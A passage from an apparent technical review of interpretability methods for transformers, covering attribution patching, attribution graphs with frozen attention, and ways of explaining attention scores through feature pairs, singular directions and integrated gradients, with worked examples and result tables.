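An edge is evidence that removing the source changes the target fairly consistently when every part of the model is free to respond. It doesn't show whether the effect came through the residual stream, an OV circuit, an intermediate feature or a changed attention pattern. In one case, Kendiukhov found edges from a DNA damage feature in layer 0 to another in layer 5, from the layer-5 feature to a cell-division feature in layer 17, and from the layer-0 feature to the layer-17 feature. The study describes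 the last edge as a "skip connection" that bypasses the layer-5 feature, but the same edge would appear if the whole effect passed through that feature. Testing for a bypass would require holding the layer-5 feature at its original value while removing the layer-0 feature.

The thresholds also favor connections that have similar effects in every cell. If removing a source raises its target by 1 in half the cells and lowers it by 1 in the other half, depending on where a head attends, the average change is zero. The thresholds then remove the edge, even though the source affects the target in every cell. Cohen's d is also a poor measure of a change's absolute size. A change of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005 scores 2, while a change of 1 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.25.

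Features picked at random would overlap with coactivation statistics almost as much as the targets found by tracing do, though Kendiukhov presents this overlap as validation. Of the targets found by tracing, 91–95% were also targets in a graph of features that tend to be active together, but that graph includes 89–95% of all features in the layers concerned.

The later study traced all 4,065 active features in layer 5 and found about 1.39 million edges to three later layers. Eight of the twenty most connected features had no biological label, so the first study's practice of tracing only well-labeled features would have missed them. But the later study used only 20 cells. If changes are normally distributed around zero, about 4% of them will exceed |d| = 0.5 by chance in a sample of 20, and practically none in a sample of 200. The edges make up about 2.5% of all possible pairs, so a good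 part of them could be noise. (The comparison is rough, because many features never respond at all and the consistency threshold removes some chance results.)

When Kendiukhov removed three features from the same biological pathway together, the effect was 59% of the sum of their individual effects. A map built by removing one feature at a time therefore doesn't predict what happens when several change at once.

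### Gradient approximations

Each perturbation requires its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to test one by one. Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from a linear approximation:

effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the measure L changes as the activation changes. Two forward runs give the old and new activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The method approximates patching fairly well for small changes, such as those to a single head's output, but badly for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream.

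Attribution patching also tends to miss routing effects, which *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces to the softmax. Suppose a head has two candidates with scores of 8 and 0, so the first gets 99.97% of the attention. The softmax is saturated here, meaning its curve is almost flat, and the attention weight changes by only about 0.0003 per unit of score. If the new prompt lowers the first score to −2, the attention weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate is 10 × −0.0003, or about −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small because the gradient at 8 doesn't reflect the steep part of the curve between 8 and −2.

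Saturated attention shrinks the gradients through a head's queries and keys but not those through its values, because the head's output is linear in its values. Attribution patching therefore gives almost the same result as it would with frozen attention, which can make a component that controls routing look unimportant.

Kramár and colleagues correct the error in an improved method called AtP\*. For a changed query or key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from that point on:

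effect ≈ Σ_j ΔA_ij · (gradient of L with respect to A_ij)

In the example, ΔA for the first candidate is now the true −0.88. The formula has the same form as the routing effect defined earlier, with the gradient in place of the value each position would deliver to the target. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward runs. In tests on Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the original method ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed attention sharply. The correction removed most of these errors.

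The correction applies only to queries and keys themselves. An earlier neuron that acts by changing a later head's query can still score close to zero, because its gradient passes through the saturated softmax. The estimate also remains linear in everything after the corrected head, including the attention patterns of later layers.

Estimates can also be wrong when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* reduces this risk with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect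 keeps that effect from cancelling the direct one.

Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to decide which components to actually patch. An overestimate does little harm because patching the component exposes the error, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be patched. To limit this risk, they patch random subsets of the components and use the results to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component they missed.

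## Tracing backward from an output through weight paths

Forward perturbation starts with a component and measures what it affects. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, it is usually quicker to start at the answer's logit and work backward, because any of thousands of components may have contributed.

The first step in tracing backward from a logit is to take the dot product of each component's output with that logit's row of W_U. The logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with the same row, and the stream is the sum of the component outputs, so each result is one component's direct contribution to the logit. This is called direct logit attribution, and it leaves out contributions that pass through later components. Finding those requires tracing further back through each component that wrote to the output.

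### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues continue the trace through sparse features to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes include the active features, the prompt's tokens and the output logits, and each edge is one node's linear contribution to another.

The researchers start from a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. This model often predicts a different token from the original because reconstruction errors compound across layers, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, and use these values as constants. At every layer and position, they also add an error term, which is the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each error term also becomes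 a node. This construction guarantees that the local model's activations and logits match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is the change in the target's pre-activation per unit of source activation. (This A is an edge in the graph, not an attention weight.) The weight is

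w_s→t = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ · J_ℓ · e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's input vector. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the target. J_ℓ is a backward Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that maps a direction at the target's layer and position back to layer ℓ at the source's position.

To compute J, the researchers backpropagate through the original model, using stop-gradients to treat three quantities as constants. Treating the MLP outputs as constants excludes from the edge any influence that passes through other features, which the graph shows as a chain of edges instead. Treating the attention patterns as constants makes the derivative ignore any effect the source has on where a head attends. Treating the normalization denominators as constants removes the last nonlinearity between the two features.

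The remaining paths are all linear. At each layer, a path either stays at its position through the residual connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by A_ij · W_OV. The matrix for a whole path is the product of the matrices for its steps, and J is the sum of these products over all paths. Backpropagation computes this sum without listing the paths.

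Suppose a source with activation 4 can reach a target through two heads. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5 on the source's position and an OV virtual weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.3 per unit of source activation. The second has an attention weight of 0.1 and a virtual weight of −1, so it contributes −0.1. The sum, w, is 0.2, and the edge is 4 · 0.2 = 0.8. If the target also receives 0.9 from another feature and −0.2 from an error node, its pre-activation is 1.5.

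The incoming edges always add up to the target's pre-activation, apart from constant biases. The pre-activation is a dot product with the residual stream, and everything in the stream came from a token embedding, a feature or an error term. With attention and normalization held constant, each of these sources contributes through a linear map, so its contribution doesn't depend on the others.

For each target, the researchers run one backward pass from e_t and take the dot product of the resulting gradient with every earlier node's output, which gives all the incoming edges at once. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, about a hundred per token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning before anyone can read it.

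To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then, in the remaining graph, the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because pruning ignores signs, two edges with weights of +5 and −5 into the same node count as highly influential even though they cancel.

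The choice of features affects the length of the paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. On average, the path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps the original model takes.

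A trace can also stop early at an error node, which has no incoming edges, so whatever produced it stays unexplained. In one prompt, a user used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses these graphs to explain why the language model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Tracing back from "an", the researchers found features that promote the article and, further back, features for "accountant", the word the model is about to write. When they changed the accountant features and froze all the others, leaving only direct connections to the output, the effect on the article was much weaker than when later features could respond. Most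 of the influence therefore passes through those later features.

### Trained matrices, recorded attention

An edge in such a graph is a weight path in the sense that its vectors and W_OV matrices are trained parameters, but the attention weights recorded on that prompt scale the edge and can reverse its sign. In the example with two heads, w was 0.2. If the heads swapped attention weights on another prompt, w would be 0.1 · 0.6 − 0.5 · 1 = −0.44. The source would then inhibit the target instead of supporting it, although no parameter had changed.

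*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the edges as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators. This is an advantage over attribution patching, where the linear estimate can be far off for large changes. Setting the source to zero in the frozen model lowers the target's pre-activation by exactly A_s→t if the features in between are held fixed. In the original model, the same change could also alter attention, which the edge does not measure.

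Later work uses the same approach with other models and nodes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies it to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and lists the recorded attention probabilities among the quantities its gradients depend on. *ADAG* (2026) traces between the model's own MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoder. It freezes the gradients through MLPs in the layers between those neurons.

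### What happened to "National"

Such a graph explains only part of how the model completes the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Ameisen and colleagues traced back from the output "DAG" and found three main paths, which start at features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features feed features for writing its first letter in the right place, such as an A in the middle for "Analytics". These letter features feed a group of features for writing "DAG", which raises the logit for that output. The edges from each word to its letter pass through OV circuits, since the information has to travel from the word to the end of the prompt. Other features represent being inside an acronym or just after an N that begins one.

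The researchers suspect that "National", which has almost no influence in this graph, acts mainly through attention patterns. The prompt already contains the N, so the model has to continue with the second word's initial. "National" might, for example, help the heads at the end of the prompt attend to the words that follow it. Freezing attention would hide this effect completely.

Their intervention experiments cannot test this suspicion, because they also hold attention at its original values. A suitable test would replace "National" with a word that has a different initial and run the model twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention recomputed. If the suspicion is right, "DAG" should lose much more probability in the second run.

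The omission is worse when the whole task is choosing where to attend. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" in the question, but it doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Looking further, the researchers found three features that the trace had not led to. These are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role.

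The same would happen on the indirect-object task. A trace with frozen attention would run from "Mary" through a mover head to the output and miss the inhibition heads, because they alter the mover heads' queries.

### Walking back along attention edges

Other methods trace paths between token positions instead of between features. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final vector at the last position, which is the sum of the residual connection, the MLP output and, for each head and source position, the vector A_ij · W_OV · x_j. They keep the terms above a threshold and repeat the procedure at each position that supplied one, until they reach the input.

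A vector z counts as important if it lies close to the total y that it helped to form:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of its entries' absolute values. Dividing each candidate's proximity by the candidates' total proximity gives shares that sum to 1. If y is (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1 and the shares are 75% and 25%.

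On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching. Several other heads appeared on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Patching does this subtraction automatically, whereas routes can show everything that contributed to a single prediction. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, which automatically patches one connection after another.

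The calculation treats attention weights as constants, so, like an attribution graph, it doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. It is also less specific about the target, because it ranks a vector by its share of the total rather than by its effect on any logit. A head that writes strongly against "Mary" can rank as high as one that writes in its favor.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use a simpler version that scores each attention edge by the attention weight times the length of the value vector at the source position. Starting at the answer position, they keep the 15 strongest incoming edges, move to the positions these come from, and repeat for four hops. They skip self-edges and the first token, which often serves as an attention sink. Building the whole graph takes one forward pass, whereas patching every head in GPT-2 small once takes 145.

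To test whether the selected edges matter, they set those attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the damage with the damage from removing ten random sets of the same number of edges. The figures below are averages over 100 prompts. They show the drop in the answer's logit for induction, and the drop in the difference between the two names' logits for the indirect-object task. A failure is a prompt on which removing the selected edges did no more damage than removing random ones.

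| Task and model | Selected edges | Random edges | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The selected edges clearly matter, but random edges are a weak control. Suppose a head gives one position 91% of its attention and nine others 1% each. Removing the first edge takes away 91 times as much attention as removing any one of the others, so it will probably do more damage even if that position has no special significance. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of each gap comes from this difference and that they have not measured how much. A fairer control would remove random edges carrying the same total attention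 as the selected ones.

They also found that, on induction prompts, the edges almost always include known previous-token and induction heads, but only sometimes the known heads in later layers. Picking up the previous-token heads sets the method apart from attribution graphs. On the Aunt Sally sentence, an attribution graph would give the previous-token head little weight, because the induction head copies "Sally" and not the information carried over from "Aunt". A walk along attention edges treats everything at a position as one unit, so it can go from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". That is the right place, but the walk reaches it only because the edge is strong, which does not establish that "Aunt" is why the induction head attended to "Sally".

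### Sending credit through queries and keys

To capture that reason, the trace has to follow the attention scores as well as the values. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry the target token's unembedding vector backward through the model along two kinds of pathway. Content pathways determine what a component passes on, and control pathways determine how much of it. (An earlier version of the paper, *Dual Path Attribution*, describes the same method.)

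In many current models, each MLP neuron multiplies a gate value by a content value, and both depend on the residual stream. If the gate is 2 and the content is 3, the neuron outputs 6. Freezing the gate attributes all 6 units to whatever produced the content, while freezing the content attributes them all to whatever produced the gate. Adding the two attributions would give 12, so the method takes a weighted average whose weights sum to 1. With equal weights, each side gets 3 and the total is 6.

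In an attention head, values are the content pathway, while queries and keys are the control pathways. The value pathway uses the recorded attention weights, as an attribution graph does. For the other two, the method first calculates how the head's contribution to the target responds to each attention score:

δ_ij = A_ij · (v_j − v̄_i)

Here v_j is what position j would contribute if it had all the attention, and v̄_i is the head's current contribution. The method then passes δ_ij back through the query and key matrices. By default, values get half the weight, and queries and keys get a quarter each.

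This breaks exact additivity, because softmax is not a simple product like the one in the gated neuron. In the earlier example with two positions, the scores were ln 3 and 0, the transported values were 1 and 4, and the head delivered 1.75. The value pathway accounts for all 1.75. The query pathway gives

ln 3 · 0.75 · (1 − 1.75) + 0 · 0.25 · (4 − 1.75) ≈ −0.62

and the key pathway gives the same. The weighted average is 0.5 · 1.75 − 0.5 · 0.62 ≈ 0.57, about a third of what the head delivered. The rest belongs to a constant term in the linear approximation, which the method drops.

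The loss per layer is much smaller in a real model because residual connections carry much of the credit past the heads. Jantsch and colleagues measured it at about 2.3%. The normalized gap between the summed scores and the target logit was 0.73 at the input tokens, roughly what such losses would add up to over 32 layers. A standard method that multiplies inputs by gradients had a gap of 1.01. The scores are therefore better suited to ranking tokens and components than to dividing a logit among them.

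The researchers tested the rankings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed the highest-ranked items and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell, then kept only those items and measured how much of the probability remained. The scores below combine both tests, and higher is better. Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the original level.

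| What the method ranks | Target propagation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, factual statements | 28.1 | 19.6 (attention in the last layer) |
| Tokens, reading comprehension | 74.8 | 72.4 (average attention) |
| Tokens, film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 (attention in the last layer) |
| Components, factual statements | 123.5 | 92.8 (heads ranked by activation size) |
| Components, indirect-object task | 86.9 | 92.9 (heads ranked by activation size) |

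The method's lead is large on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On reading comprehension, simply averaging the attention weights does nearly as well. Jantsch and colleagues also claim the best overall result on the indirect-object task in their text, but in their own figures the simple ranking by activation size does better. They explain that their method finds the most helpful components very early, which raises the answer's probability above 140% of the original, and then loses points as opposing components return.

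They also compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads with those from exact activation patching on 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. On the reading comprehension data, target propagation took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371.

The user chooses how much weight to give each pathway. Token rankings were best with 50–70% of the weight on content, whereas component rankings were best with about 20%, so the researchers use 50% as a compromise. The method can reveal which components affect attention, but it cannot measure what share of an effect goes through attention, because the user sets that share in advance.

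Saturated attention is a problem here, as it is in attribution patching. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, every δ_ij is tiny, so little credit flows through the queries and keys, even if they are the reason the head attends there.

### Crediting whatever raised the score

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents Unpack, a method that avoids the softmax derivative. Unpack first divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to, according to what each one delivered. In its key branch, it then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote there, in proportion to how much each added to the attention score. If a match on "Aunt" supplied 90% of the score for "Sally", the source of that match gets 90% of the credit, even when the softmax is saturated. Similar branches follow the queries and values,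 and each of the three branches gets a third of the credit. Unpack handles MLP neurons the same way, using their inputs in place of attention scores.

Proportional shares become unstable when contributions cancel. If two components add +1.0 and −0.9 to a score, the total is 0.1, so their shares would be +10 and −9 times the available credit. Chen and colleagues limit this amplification, but their method is not exactly additive.

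The test traced the model's answer backward on 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small and measured how often the correct name, such as "Mary", received the most credit of any token. The best version of the method, which follows all three branches and also weights each position by how well its value aligns with the head's actual output, achieved 97%. The other two three-branch versions achieved 64% and 51%, and the three that follow only keys achieved between 1% and 21%. Much of the difference comes from the first token, which absorbs credit as an attention sink. When that token is excluded, all the three-branch versions reach 98–99% and the key-only versions reach 38–58%.

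The 97% is weak evidence that the method explains routing. The mover heads copy "Mary" from its position in the sentence, so a trace through the values alone might also rank it first, and none of the six versions tests this. Chen and colleagues recognize that copying inflates the result and designed a second test around the two occurrences of "John". They traced the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" and found a credit of 22.2 at the first "John" and 7.3 at the second. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second position received 23.9 when they traced that name and 8.7 when they traced an unrelated one. So the repeated "John" gets about as little credit for "John" as an unrelated name would, which fits the known circuit, where repeating a name triggers its suppression.

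The first "John" also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The difference ranged from 24.7 to 80.9 and did not grow steadily with model size.

Unpack can also start from a head in the middle of the model. The researchers used this to look for the connections Wang and colleagues found by patching. The table shows how often a head of the expected kind was among the 100 strongest contributors, and the median rank among attention heads of the first such head.

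| Later head | Input | Expected earlier head | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover | Query | Inhibition | 100% | 1 |
| Inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token | 95% | 1 |
| Inhibition | Value | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction | Key | Previous-token | 98% | 3 |

The last row is the connection that Merullo and colleagues could not detect in the weights of GPT-2 small. Tracing it on one prompt is probably easier, because the previous-token head has then recorded one particular token rather than every possible one.

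These rankings count only the type of input (query, key or value) that the earlier work had identified for each connection. Without that filter, MLPs and early attention heads get large totals because many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues cannot yet rank contributors without knowing which type of input to look at, and they have tested the method only on the indirect-object task, where the answer was already known.

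## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Unpack can trace a high attention score back to the earlier head that raised it. But a head can write several pieces of information at once, so knowing which head raised the score doesn't tell us which piece the later head matched. Kamath and colleagues look for that piece by splitting the score into contributions from pairs of features.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

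The method uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. They rewrite the stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias b and a reconstruction error ε:

x = Σ_f a_f · d_f + b + ε

Substituting this for both positions in the score x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j and multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f · a_g · (d_fᵀ · W_QK · d_g) + terms containing b or ε

where f runs over the features at the query position and g over those at the key position. Each term is a QK attribution, and together the terms add up exactly to the score. The number in brackets depends only on the weights, apart from normalization and rotary embeddings. The activations in front of it depend on the text.

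Suppose a feature for "Mary" has activation 3 at the query position and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle has activation 2. At the key position, a feature for "the token before this was Mary" has activation 2 and the aunt-or-uncle feature has activation 4. If the bracketed weight is 0.5 for the two Mary features, 0.25 for the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself and 0 for the mixed pairs, the score is

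3 · 2 · 0.5 + 2 · 4 · 0.25 = 5

Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the query side, the key side, or both lowers the score by 2. Those 2 points depend on the feature being present on both sides, so separate totals for the query features and the key features would count them twice.

Kamath and colleagues found two independent matches of this kind when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The mixed pairs contributed little. The researchers call even this explanation a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pair also raised the score.

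The bias terms work differently on the two sides. The query-side bias paired with a key feature gives the head a standing preference for positions with that feature, whatever the query position contains. The key-side bias paired with a query feature adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so such a term leaves the pattern unchanged however large it is. (Normalization and rotary embeddings can make the amounts differ between positions.)

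### Finding the heads that carried an edge

Explaining a score is useful only if the head matters to the answer. An attribution graph with frozen attention doesn't identify the heads that matter, because each edge sums the contributions of every route between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all, which gives 13 options at each attention layer. That makes 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, without counting the different positions a route can pass through.

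Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and no route passes through two heads in a row. The part of an edge that one head h carries, called its head loading, is then

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_OV^h · v_s) · A^h_ij

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source at position j and the target at position i, and v_s and v_t are their feature directions. Suppose a_s is 4 and a_t is 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV virtual weight of 0.5 has a loading of 2. Another head attends more strongly to the source, with a weight of 0.8, but its virtual weight is only 0.05, so its loading is 0.32. The loading, and not the attention weight alone, determines which head's scores are worth explaining.

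Placing features on the residual stream makes the treatment of MLP layers less exact. The original nonlinear MLP then lies between source and target, so the edges are no longer linear as they are in a transcoder graph, and the MLP's gradient may describe only the prompt being studied. The researchers also tried placing features on attention layer outputs, which keeps the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

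### Names, opposites and correct answers

In the Aunt Sally sentence, a small set of heads carried information from the first "Sally" to the end of the text. Two kinds of match raised their attention scores, one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles. To test the second, the researchers scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the intervention acted by changing where the heads attended. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze attention in the other heads.

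The explanation now includes the first "Aunt", which the frozen trace had left out. Most of the edges from it to "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges run through the same heads, which match first names with the titles before them.

The same analysis partly explains how Haiku completes "Le contraire de "petit" est" with "grand". An earlier attribution graph showed features for "small" feeding features for "large" without explaining the reversal. A limited set of heads carries these edges, and query-side features for the idea of an opposite help direct their attention. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing key-side adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

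In the question about the end of World War II, 1945 is option B. The decisive key feature there represents correct answers. It raises the attention score partly through the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The tendency is stronger when the query position also has features for answering a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the correct-answer feature on option B's tokens and, in further runs, also injected it into option A or C. They report that the results validated the mechanism.

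The graph does not fully explain how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. The correct-answer feature appears to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the end of World War II in the question. Error nodes obscure the connections between those positions, so the explanation stops one step before the factual knowledge.

### Similar inputs, opposite conclusions

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the token "banana", mostly from generic noun features and some banana features. The inputs differ a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers.

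Different heads carry the information in the yellow and red cases. Kamath and colleagues call the first group concordance heads and the second discordance heads. A match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the concordance heads' attention from the color's position to "banana" and lowers the discordance heads'. A match between "red" and "banana" does the reverse. The two groups' OV circuits then turn what they read at "banana" into different judgments.

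The researchers tested this by suppressing a yellow feature and injecting a red one in the queries of both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head from either group also changed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. One explanation is that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but only has to fail one to count as wrong.

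The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. In this case, a feature at "23" for numbers five apart matches the second number in the sum. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the sum, or the color of a banana, and then compares it with the statement. Haiku may still do this, since the graphs have gaps, and the researchers describe their account of these heads as preliminary.

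### Reading the directions from the QK matrix

QK attributions depend on a trained feature dictionary, and whatever the dictionary misses goes into the error terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 paper, instead divides the space of queries and keys into low-rank, interpretable components and finds high scores where the features on the two sides align. A third approach takes the directions from the head's own weights. SVD writes W_QK as a sum of components, so the score is

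s_ij = Σ_k (x_iᵀ · u_k) · σ_k · (v_kᵀ · x_j)

where u_k is a direction the head reads at the query position, v_k is the matching direction at the key position, and σ_k is the singular value. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few terms usually account for a high attention score. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and call the rest the signal. On 256 indirect-object prompts, the signal typically had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one term, which makes sense if a single direction can indicate adjacency. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many because it has to compare token identities.

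The rule can make a score look simpler than it is. If the terms are 5, 5, 5, −4, −4 and −4, removing one 5 leaves a sum of −2, so the rule selects only one term even though three are equally large. Interventions give better evidence. When Franco and Crovella removed the selected signal from an earlier head's output, the model's preference for the right name fell for almost all the connections they tested, and doubling the signal raised it. The altered stream generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. They also made comparison edits along random directions that the head wasn't using.

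They found the connections to test by tracing signals backward from the mover heads, using one forward run per prompt and no patching. At each step, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the contributions. About half the heads in the most frequent connections belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found (a precision of 0.52), and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may also belong to the circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the inhibition head 8.6. The trace covered only heads that gave one position more than half their attention, and left out MLP layers and attention to the first token.

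### From scores to attention weights

A signal matters to routing only if it raises one position's score relative to the others'. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore look for attention-causal communication (ACC), the signals without which a head would not have attended to a given position. A poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes a linear substitute for softmax called relative attention, a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. Because relative attention is linear, it can be divided exactly among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

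Relative attention can be high for a position that gets little attention. If three positions score 2, 4 and −10, the first has a relative attention of 2 − (−3) = 5 but gets only 12% of the attention. If they score 2, 0 and 0, the first has a relative attention of 2 but gets 79%. This happens because a very low score affects the average as much as a high one does but barely affects the softmax.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, an improved method that uses the real softmax instead of this substitute. ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. Mover head 9.9 comes after 108 heads, nine MLP layers and the embedding, so with 64 directions it has more than 7,500 candidates on each side.

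To rank the candidates for a head's attention to position j, they use a technique called integrated gradients. It scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way:

IG_c = ∫₀¹ p_j(t) · (C_cj − Σ_k p_k(t) · C_ck) dt

Here C_ck is what candidate c adds to the score of position k, and p(t) is the softmax of the scores after each is multiplied by t. Attention is uniform at t = 0 and matches the original pattern at t = 1. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at position j with its attention-weighted average across all positions.

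Integrated gradients also works when the softmax is saturated. Suppose two positions score 8 and 0, and one candidate supplies 6 of the 8 points. Multiplying the gradient at the final scores by those 6 points attributes about 0.002 of the attention to that candidate. Integrated gradients attributes about 0.37 to it, which is three quarters of the rise in attention from 0.50 to 0.9997, because the path from equal scores to the final scores includes the steep part of the softmax curve.

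ACC++ then removes candidates from the score calculation, highest-ranked first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times an equal share. With 20 positions and a factor of 2.5, the threshold is 12.5%. It handles the query and key sides separately, and each time it recalculates the softmax over all positions. The ranking stays fixed, so the resulting set may not be the smallest possible.

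Rotary embeddings had prevented Merullo and colleagues from calculating query and key composition in newer models. ACC++ moves the rotation out of the matrix and applies it to the token vectors, so the same W_QK and SVD work for every distance between tokens. Position still affects how much a written vector adds to a score, but the position is known for a given prompt. This rewriting requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, as they do in the models tested.

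The resulting circuits are smaller than those from the earlier ACC method, by factors that range from less than 2 to more than 100:

| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gender pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

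The smaller circuits agree with published ones about as well as the larger circuits do. Removing the smaller circuits' signals from the running model also changed its performance on the indirect-object task much more than removing random signals did. The second test matters because a signal can be necessary for one head's attention without affecting the model's answer.

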